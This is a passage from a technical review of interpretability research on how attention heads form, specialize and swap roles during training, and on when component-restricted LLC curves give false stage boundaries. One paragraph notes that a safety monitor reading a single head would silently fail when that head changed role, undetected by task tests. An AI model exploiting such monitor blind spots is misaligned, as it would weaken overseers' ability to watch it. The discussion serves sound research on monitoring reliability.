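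Specialization may cause the LLC to fall, since two heads with separate ranges seem simpler than two with overlapping ones. The researchers find this explanation intuitive but do not consider it established. The LLC also falls slightly in a one-head version of the model, which has no second head with which to divide the numbers. Some other simplification must cause at least that fall, and it could contribute to the larger one in the two-head model. The LLC falls even without weight decay, which pushes weights towards zero.

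Urdshals and Urdshals chose their stage boundaries partly by eye, using both the curves and the maps of what the heads copy. They note that a rule based only on peaks and troughs would have missed the head-overlap stage. The circuit rank can also be misleading. In a version without layer normalization, it fell sharply while the model's accuracy was only 20%, whereas the LLC began to fall later, when the heads split the numbers. A weight-restricted LLC for each head would test the link between specialization and the fall in the whole-model LLC more directly, especially with the one-head model as a control.

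## Component changes in larger language models

In larger language models, some attention heads form just as the average loss curve visibly bends. Others later take over each other's roles, with no lasting effect on performance at the tasks they support. These exchanges could be hidden transitions, but they were compared with task scores, not with whole-model loss or curvature.

### Transitions that show in the loss

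The best-known component change that is visible in the loss curve is the formation of induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) followed 34 transformers through training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads appear abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. The loss curve has a small bump in the same window, the only time in training when the fall in loss speeds up. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, have no bump.

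The change is visible on the loss curve because it affects so much of the text. Before the window, the models' loss on the 500th token of a text was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. Afterwards, it was about 0.4 nats lower. If this extra 0.25 nats builds up with the logarithm of position from the 50th token on, it lowers the average loss over a 512-token text by about 0.15 nats. Few skills lower the loss that much, and Olsson and colleagues remark that many interesting behaviours, such as arithmetic, would be "microscopic on the loss curve".

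This gain is net of some losses. For example, in the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues tested whether induction heads cause the improvement in models' use of long contexts. They altered the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token as well as the current one, which makes induction possible in a single layer. One-layer models then learned to use long contexts, and deeper models did so earlier than before. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of this ability. For the largest models, the only evidence is that induction heads form at about the same time as the improvement, based on 15 points in training.

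The bump shows the window in which induction heads form, but not when each head forms. In the small reference model, the two induction heads finished developing several thousand steps apart. A gap of 5,000 steps in that model is about half a billion tokens, a fifth of the window that Olsson and colleagues found. Several heads could therefore form one after another within a single bump.

#### Syntactic attention in BERT

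In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a similar case in BERT, a transformer that learns to fill in masked words using the text on both sides. Some of its heads learn to attend from a word to others grammatically linked to it, such as from a verb to its object. They trained the 12-layer version from three random seeds and measured how well the heads' attention recovers the grammatical links in a sentence.

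That score jumps at the start of a steep drop in the loss, which lasts from about step 20,000 to step 30,000. The score soon levels off, but the loss keeps dropping, and the model then abruptly gets better at telling grammatical sentences from nearly identical ungrammatical ones. The drop therefore includes two transitions, first in the heads and then in behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also tracked the squared length of the loss gradient, a rough approximation to the Fisher information. It rose sharply while syntactic attention was forming and began a slow decline when grammatical accuracy started to rise sharply, so it marks the second transition, which the loss does not separate from the first. It is weaker evidence about curvature than the Hessian trace, because the gradient also depends on how far the model is from a minimum. The experiment compares a change in heads with both the loss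 and a curvature-like signal in the same training runs, but its score for syntactic attention covers all the heads together, so it does not show when each one specialized.

When a penalty discouraged syntactic attention throughout training, the jump disappeared. At step 100,000, the loss was 2.02, compared with 1.77 in ordinary training, and accuracy on the grammar test was 67% instead of 74%. Rewarding syntactic attention throughout training also raised the loss, to 2.39, so the model needs this attention but does not benefit from being pushed towards more of it.

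The runs with the penalty also contain a possible hidden transition. The model abruptly improved at predicting a word from a long stretch of surrounding text, then from successively shorter stretches, while its overall validation loss fell smoothly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a smooth loss curve can hide many such transitions. They occur on particular kinds of data, and nobody has traced them to particular heads.

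### Heads that change while the task score holds

Olsson and colleagues and Chen and colleagues studied how an ability first appears. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, asked what happens to the responsible heads afterwards. They used the Pythia models, which have 154 public checkpoints covering 300 billion tokens of training, and studied sizes from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on four tasks:

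- **Indirect objects:** after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", predict "Mary".
- **Pronouns:** choose "he" or "she" for a person named earlier.
- **Later years:** complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32.
- **Verb agreement:** after "The keys on the cabinet", prefer "are" to "is".

For each task and checkpoint, the researchers looked for a *circuit*, the smallest set of connections between components that preserves at least 80% of the model's performance. They tested each candidate by replacing the activations on all other connections with those from an altered prompt, such as one in which Mary gives the drink.

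In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4:6 began copying the correct name to the output after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, 5:9, raised the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this function near the end of training, just as head 11:0 gained it. Performance on the tasks did not fall in either case.

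The model's method for identifying indirect objects also stayed much the same. Some heads detect the repeated name, others pass this information on, and a last group promotes the right name or suppresses the wrong one. For each of these three steps, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the total effect came from heads of the expected type. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and it did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function. They did not run this test on the other three tasks.

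Turnover depends on the model and the task. Tigges and colleagues measured turnover by the *Jaccard similarity* of two circuits, which is the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. Circuits in larger models overlapped more from checkpoint to checkpoint and fluctuated less. The pronoun circuit changed substantially even late in training.

Some of this fluctuation probably involves minor components. The search for the smallest circuit starts over at each checkpoint, so a component near the cut-off can drop out after a very small change. When the researchers weighted connections by importance, similarity to the final circuit rose much more smoothly.

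#### Induction heads in billion-parameter models

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports the turnover of induction heads. It covers up to ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. A head counts as an induction head if it attends to the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much as uniform attention would.

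The first set of induction heads in each model has a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.3 with the final set. The final sets have only three or four heads, so a single head changes the similarity a lot. OLMo 1B only gained heads, and its similarity is 0.33 because it went from one head to three. The other two models lost strong heads. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times uniform attention to 3 and 1 times.

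A head that loses the attention pattern may still be important for induction. Xu tested this by removing heads and measuring the model's accuracy on repeated random tokens:

- In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that later lost the pattern cost 10.2 percentage points when induction first formed and nothing at the end of training. They had become *attention sinks*, which attend mostly to the first token whatever the text.
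- In OLMoE, removing head 6:1 still cost 3.1 points at the end. It had switched to attending to earlier copies of the current token, which is one step of the induction computation.

Counting heads by attention pattern therefore overstates how many leave the circuit. The final effects are small in absolute terms because the models get only about 4 to 5% of these predictions right, but Xu compared these effects with those of removing random heads from the same layers.

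The largest change in the study was in OLMo 1B, where the share of heads that are attention sinks rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, a difference of about 160 heads. The study has no measurement in between, so the rise could have been sudden or spread over 147 billion tokens. In the other two models, the share rose gradually. Xu compares the timing of the sinks with that of the induction heads, which formed more than ten times earlier in OLMo 1B, but not with the loss. The OLMo checkpoints are public, so other researchers could make that comparison.

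Each of these models comes from a single training run. Xu cites a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, in which six runs of a 51-million-parameter model used different sets of heads for the same skill. That model trained on simple children's stories, with an added task of recalling a codeword given earlier in the text. The added task makes it easy to date when the skill begins, and the outputs of the responsible heads became more varied as accuracy on it rose. The paper again compares the timing of changes in the heads with a task score. New runs of the billion-parameter models may show the same general pattern of turnover, but probably in different heads.

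### Head roles in a 7-billion-parameter model

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracked every head and MLP in OLMo-7B as the model learned to recall facts. The study used 160 facts of ten kinds, such as capitals, company headquarters and film directors. It covered 40 snapshots from 20 billion to 838 billion training tokens, plus the final model, trained on 2.7 trillion.

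At each snapshot, they traced every predicted token back through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then assigned each component one of four roles, choosing the broadest for which it qualified. The last column of the table shows the estimated chance that a head has the same role at the next snapshot, typically about 20 billion tokens later.

| Role | What the head helps predict | Heads at the start | Heads at the end | Chance of keeping the role |
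|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Tokens throughout the sentence | 94 | 233 | 95% |
| Entity | The subject and the answer | 0 | 13 | 45% |
| Relation-answer | Answers to one kind of question | 8 | 78 | 72% |
| Answer-specific | The answer to a single question | 11 | 99 | 48% |
| Inactive | None of these | 911 | 601 | 96% |

The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads mostly kept their role, but answer-specific heads had only a 48% chance of keeping theirs from one snapshot to the next, so they kept it for about two snapshots on average, or roughly 40 billion tokens. Between 419 billion and 838 billion tokens, heads switched between inactive and answer-specific more than 400 times in each direction. The model had already reached 80% accuracy on places by 104 billion tokens and on people's names by 293 billion.

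Many of these switches may reflect only small changes. An answer-specific role depends on the few tokens of one answer, so a slight change in a head's contribution can move the head across the threshold. Hakimi and colleagues report that the overall trends hold under reasonable changes to the threshold, which is better evidence for the growth in active heads than for any single switch.

They also note that only a fifth of the answer-specific heads found in either the last snapshot or the final model appear in both. The small overlap is less surprising given that almost 1.9 trillion tokens of training separate the two.

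The 32 MLPs look much steadier. Most were general from the start, and many moved to the relation-answer role around 146 to 167 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%. But the researchers used a much higher threshold for MLPs, and each MLP contains many neurons that could change roles separately. They acknowledge that large units are more likely to look general. Measuring a whole MLP can miss changes in its neurons, just as a whole-model curve can miss changes in heads.

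### Choosing which checkpoints to inspect

Of these studies, only those on induction heads and syntactic attention compare a change in heads with a whole-model signal at the same checkpoints. Both found a visible effect in that signal. These results are weak evidence of how often head changes are visible in such signals, because transitions that bend the loss are easier to notice.

In Pythia and OLMo, a steady task score during turnover does not prove that the average loss or the curvature was smooth. It does make it unlikely that the task had a large effect on the loss, because the loss changes only when the model's predictions change.

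Restricted measurements at this scale could help, but they need to cover many checkpoints. Baker and colleagues spent about $5,000 on one checkpoint of Pythia-1.4b, so thirty checkpoints would cost about $150,000.

Researchers could reduce this work by computing the loss or another whole-model signal throughout training and inspecting the heads only where that curve turns. This would work well for the induction bump, but it could miss the timing of later changes in individual heads. Suppose a detector for the 160-million-parameter Pythia model flagged only the period in which the model's abilities first appeared, and researchers inspected those checkpoints and the final one. They would see head 4:6 copying names at around 5 billion tokens and no longer doing so at 300 billion, but could not tell when it stopped.

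This matters most for a safety monitor that relies on a particular head. A monitor that read the output of head 4:6 to track which name the model was about to use would have stopped working at about 30 billion tokens. The model would still have answered correctly, so testing it on the task would not have revealed the problem.

Missing a transition could also lead to badly timed changes in training. When Chen and colleagues removed their penalty on syntactic attention during a transition, the models did worse on every measure than those trained with the penalty removed before or after it. That transition was visible in the loss. Nobody has shown that transitions not visible in the loss are equally sensitive to such changes, but if they are, a flat loss curve would not reliably indicate when it is safe to change the data or the settings.

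Inspecting components at regular intervals avoids depending on the whole-model curve, though the best interval depends on the role. Head 4:6 copied names while the token count grew from 4 billion to 30 billion, nearly three doublings, so an inspection at every doubling would have caught it at least twice. The same schedule could miss answer-specific heads in OLMo-7B, because their roles typically last only about 40 billion tokens and there would be no inspection between 419 billion and 838 billion tokens.

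Some tests take so little compute that researchers could run them at every checkpoint. Xu's test for induction heads uses 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, or 512,000 tokens. Pythia models train on about 2.1 billion tokens between most saved checkpoints, about 4,000 times as many.

However, such a test finds only the pattern it was designed for. In OLMoE, head 3:15 never passed the induction test, yet removing it lowered induction accuracy by 3.2 points. Xu also uses the *participation ratio*, which needs no target pattern and indicates how many directions a head's output varies in across prompts. For the strongest induction head in Pythia 1B, the ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, well before the head passed the induction test at 6.3 billion. But the ratio also rises when a head specializes in something else, so researchers can use it to choose which heads to examine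 at a checkpoint but not to determine what those heads have learned.

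## When a component-restricted boundary is an artifact

The curve for an attention head can turn even when the head has not changed. The turn may come from the estimator, the sampling settings, a change elsewhere in the model, or chance. A stage boundary placed at such a turn marks a change in another component, or no change at all.

### Slopes at checkpoints that are not minima

The estimator assumes a local minimum of the loss, which a checkpoint in mid-training rarely is. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, calculates what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose the loss near the checkpoint is a straight incline with gradient g and no curvature. The sampler drifts downhill until the tether balances the slope, and the estimate is

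−(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ

With the settings for the head curves (nβ = 30, γ = 200), this is −4.5‖g‖². If the length of the gradient for one head's weights rises from 0.3 to 0.5 and then falls back to 0.3, this term alone produces a dip of 0.72. For comparison, the whole-model LLC fell by 1.57 over LM3. When the tether is tight, the effects of slope and curvature roughly add, so a large positive estimate for a head would dip without becoming negative.

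Hoogland and colleagues could not explain why the estimator gives stable results away from minima. They speculate that it may measure the coefficient of another function that does have a critical point at the current weights. If so, a turn in the curve would reflect that function, whose relation to the loss is an open question.

Cai also shows that the choice of reference loss can reverse a trend. The experiment used five small networks that classify handwritten digits. From the same sampling runs, Cai computed the estimate with three different reference losses:

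| Loss subtracted from the average | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint's own loss | 253 | 373 |
| The lowest loss on the sampling path | 117 | 91 |
| The lowest loss on the final checkpoint's path | 503 | 91 |

In all five networks, the first estimate rises and the other two fall. The first is the standard choice, and the head curves also use it.

The variance of the loss along the sampling path gives an estimate that needs no reference, but at epoch 40, 77.5% of that variance was noise from evaluating the loss on small batches. The raw variance fell from epoch 40 to epoch 100, but after Cai subtracted the noise, the curve reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28% to 39%.

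This turn appeared in all five networks, but when Cai also removed the variation explained by a straight slope, the late rise remained in only two. A turn can therefore recur in every training run and still be partly due to slope rather than curvature. These were whole-model measurements on networks that are not transformers, so they do not show how often slopes distort head curves.

### Sampling errors that vary over training

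In a guide to the estimator, Hoogland and colleagues illustrate several ways sampling can fail. If the gradient steps are too large, the estimate explodes. If they are too small, it does not settle before the chain ends. If the tether is too weak, the chain moves to a better optimum and the estimate can turn negative. Settings that work at the end of training may fail earlier, so only part of a curve may be reliable.

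Other failures are hard to detect from the output. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated the coefficients of single heads over the training of a four-layer attention-only transformer. Plain SGLD, which the reference model's head curves use, did not give consistent curves, and with too large a step it could return plausible but inaccurate values. RMSProp-SGLD, the variant that did best in their benchmark, gave consistent curves and failed obviously when its step was too large. These results are a good reason to repeat the reference model's head curves with RMSProp-SGLD, though they do not prove the existing curves wrong, since the model and the settings differ.

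The same work suggests how a sampler could exaggerate a turn. In deep linear networks, plain SGLD estimated the coefficient accurately at typical minima but underestimated it at the most degenerate ones. If training moves a head from a typical minimum to a very degenerate one, the estimate would fall more than the true coefficient.

Wang and colleagues rely only on how the heads' estimates rank, but dating a boundary depends on the order of one head's coefficients at neighbouring checkpoints. The true differences between these coefficients may be very small, so even small errors can reverse the order.

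Hoogland and colleagues used the same random seed at every checkpoint, which smooths the curve, most noticeably late in training, so a smooth curve is not evidence that the estimates are precise. Recomputing the whole curve with a second seed would show which small bumps depend on the noise.

### Settings that move a boundary

In the original whole-model curve, the LM3 dip runs from step 6,500 to step 8,500. When Wang and colleagues measured the LLC on other kinds of text, the dip ran from about 5,500 to 8,000 for several datasets and flattened out for others. They think an increase in nβ from 23 to 30 is a likelier cause than the text. The dip started about 1,000 steps earlier, a shift of half the length of the original stage.

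The change in nβ is probably not the whole explanation, because γ also doubled and the number of chains fell from 20 to 4. For a quadratic loss, the estimate depends on the ratio nβ/γ. Doubling γ outweighed the increase in nβ and reduced this ratio from 0.217 (using the nβ of 21.7 that Hoogland and colleagues list) to 0.15. The later settings therefore give less weight to shallow directions, whereas raising nβ alone would give them more.

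This difference can create or remove a turn. Suppose ten flat directions gain a curvature of 2 while three directions with a curvature of 50 become flat. The exact coefficient rises by 3.5. The estimate rises by 0.14 with the original settings but falls by 0.17 with the later ones, so only the later curve would turn downwards.

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports a log-linear relationship between γ and the estimated LLC of a single trained model. Changing γ would leave the turning points in place if it multiplied every checkpoint's estimate by the same factor, but it can move them when its effect differs between checkpoints, as in the example above.

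### Changes outside the head

A change in the frozen weights can also make a head's curve turn, as in the earlier example with the loss u²v². If u grows from 0.1 to 3 over training while v stays at zero, the estimate for v still rises from about 0.0015 to 0.36 with the settings used for the head curves. A boundary in this curve would mark a real change in u, not in v.

First-layer heads can be used to check for this, because their outputs on a fixed text depend only on their own weights, the token and position embeddings, and the normalization. If a head's outputs stay the same while its curve turns, the cause must be later in the model.

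This matters for the first-layer multigram heads, whose information about simple patterns falls from LM3 on. Part of the fall could come from second-layer heads learning to use the first-layer heads' output differently. The ablation results do not rule this out, because the effect of removing a first-layer head also depends on what later heads do with its output.

### Chance turns among many curves

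The reference model has sixteen heads. Measuring each on ordinary text, on code and against a one-layer model gives 48 curves. Suppose noise gives each curve a 5% chance of a false turn during the period of interest. On average, 2.4 of the curves would then have one. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − 0.95⁴⁸ ≈ 91%

With ten data sources there would be 160 curves, and eight false turns on average.

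The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of curves. To keep the chance of any false turn at or below 5%, each curve's false-alarm rate can be at most 0.05/48, or about 0.1%. If the errors are normally distributed, a dip must then exceed about 3.1 standard errors instead of 1.6. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of chains, a dip that barely passes the uncorrected test with four chains would need about fourteen to pass the corrected one.

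The correction remains valid when errors are correlated, but agreement between curves is then weaker evidence. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) proves that if a model's gradients are nearly the same on two text distributions, then under further conditions, sampling chains with the same injected noise stay close together with high probability. Curves from several collections of ordinary English could therefore all show the same false turn.

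Some detection rules make the problem worse. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026) tracks how well each layer of an image classifier separates the classes. It marks a transition at any epoch in which at least one layer's score changes by more than 5% of its starting value. If each of twenty layers had an independent 1% chance of crossing that threshold by accident in any given epoch, the rule would mark about 18% of epochs. The paper does not test a full range of thresholds.

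Matching a turn to a whole-model boundary is weak confirmation too. Suppose a curve has three turns placed uniformly at random on a logarithmic scale between steps 500 and 50,000, and a turn counts as a match if it falls within a quarter of a doubling of one of the four LLC boundaries. Each turn has a 28% chance of matching, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one does. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by naming the head, the data and the approximate step before they look at the curves.

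### Disagreements with ablation

Ablation is a natural check on a suspicious turn, but it gives a different picture of some heads. Wang and colleagues report three cases:

| Head | Restricted LLC | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 0:0 (multigram) | Curve shaped like those of similar heads, but higher | Stands out for much of training |
| 1:6 (induction) | Clearly separate from the multigram heads | Different shape, but less clearly separate |
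| 0:5 (current-token) | Clearly separate | Rises from late LM2, peaks in LM4; less distinct overall |

The two methods can disagree without either being wrong, because they measure different things. The disagreement over 1:6 matters most here, because its development has a separate date. Its ablation score is the rise in average loss over all text, which dilutes an effect on repeated sequences. Ablation supported the date from the LLC when its effect was measured with the in-context learning score instead.

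Ablation can also produce a misleading turning point. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of head 1:3 with zero, the rise in loss peaked locally at the boundary between LM2 and LM3. The peak did not appear when they used an average output or an output from another text, so it probably depends on the choice of zero and would be poor evidence for a boundary at that step.

### A stress test on a toy model

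In 2026, a researcher tested whether the whole-model LLC follows structural change in a small non-transformer network with one hidden layer. The network must compress several features into two dimensions, which it can do by *superposition* (storing more features than it has dimensions). The change studied was a jump in the effective rank of the weight matrix from about 1.81 to 2.00.

Only about 25% of the 20 random seeds showed a clean plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was consistently higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run. But the features emerged much earlier, around step 700, so the LLC tracked the later change in rank rather than the emergence of the features.

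The researcher then varied the feature sparsity. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network stores exactly two features and has no superposition transition, yet the LLC drifted about three times as much as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. A large change in the LLC alone is therefore poor evidence of a transition.

This result weakens conclusions about the size of a change more than it weakens the dating of a turning point, because drift is different from a plateau or a peak. The experiment tested only the whole-model LLC, but head curves use the same kind of estimator and could drift similarly.

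### Checks for a local boundary

Testing one boundary thoroughly is feasible in a small model. Suppose researchers measure a head, a related head, the pair together and a control component at five checkpoints, with three sampling settings and four training runs. That makes 240 estimates. At 800 sampling steps each, they cost about as much as 192,000 training steps, or nearly four full training runs of the reference model. The most useful checks are:

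1. **Repeat the training run with new random seeds.** If noise produces a particular turn in 5% of runs, the chance of seeing it in four independent runs is about six in a million. The fall in the multigram heads' coefficients after LM2 passes this check. But new seeds do not remove an error that the slope or the tether causes in every run.

2. **Vary the sampling settings.** The turn should stay at about the same step even if the height of the curve changes. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* gives an example of such a sweep, over step size and nβ, for several training runs and checkpoints. Lee and colleagues first narrowed their settings by matching the estimates to exact values in a deep linear network. In *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, the researchers searched for one setting that worked at every checkpoint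 they selected, then inspected the sampling runs at all the others. They leave the robustness of this procedure to future work.

3. **Let several heads vary together.** If one head's curve turns only because another head has changed, the turn may disappear when both are free. In the reference model, the joint curve for the two induction heads still peaks on code, so interaction between those two heads is unlikely to explain the peaks entirely. A flat joint curve would not prove the turn false, because one head may have taken over the other's role.

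4. **Ablate the head around the same step.** The ablation should use a measure of the specific behaviour, such as the in-context learning score, and more than one replacement value. The tests that removed one induction head at a time are the best example.

5. **Measure a control component.** This could be a head that researchers expect to stay the same, or a random set of weights of equal size. If the control turns at the same step, the sampler or a change across the whole model is a likelier cause than specialization in the head. *Feature Targeted LLC Estimation Distinguishes SAE Features from Random Directions* makes a similar comparison between random directions and features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that looks for interpretable directions in a model's activations. The researchers were unsure beforehand how the two should differ. A control is more informative with a prediction,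 for example that an induction head's curve will peak on code at a given step while a multigram head's will not.
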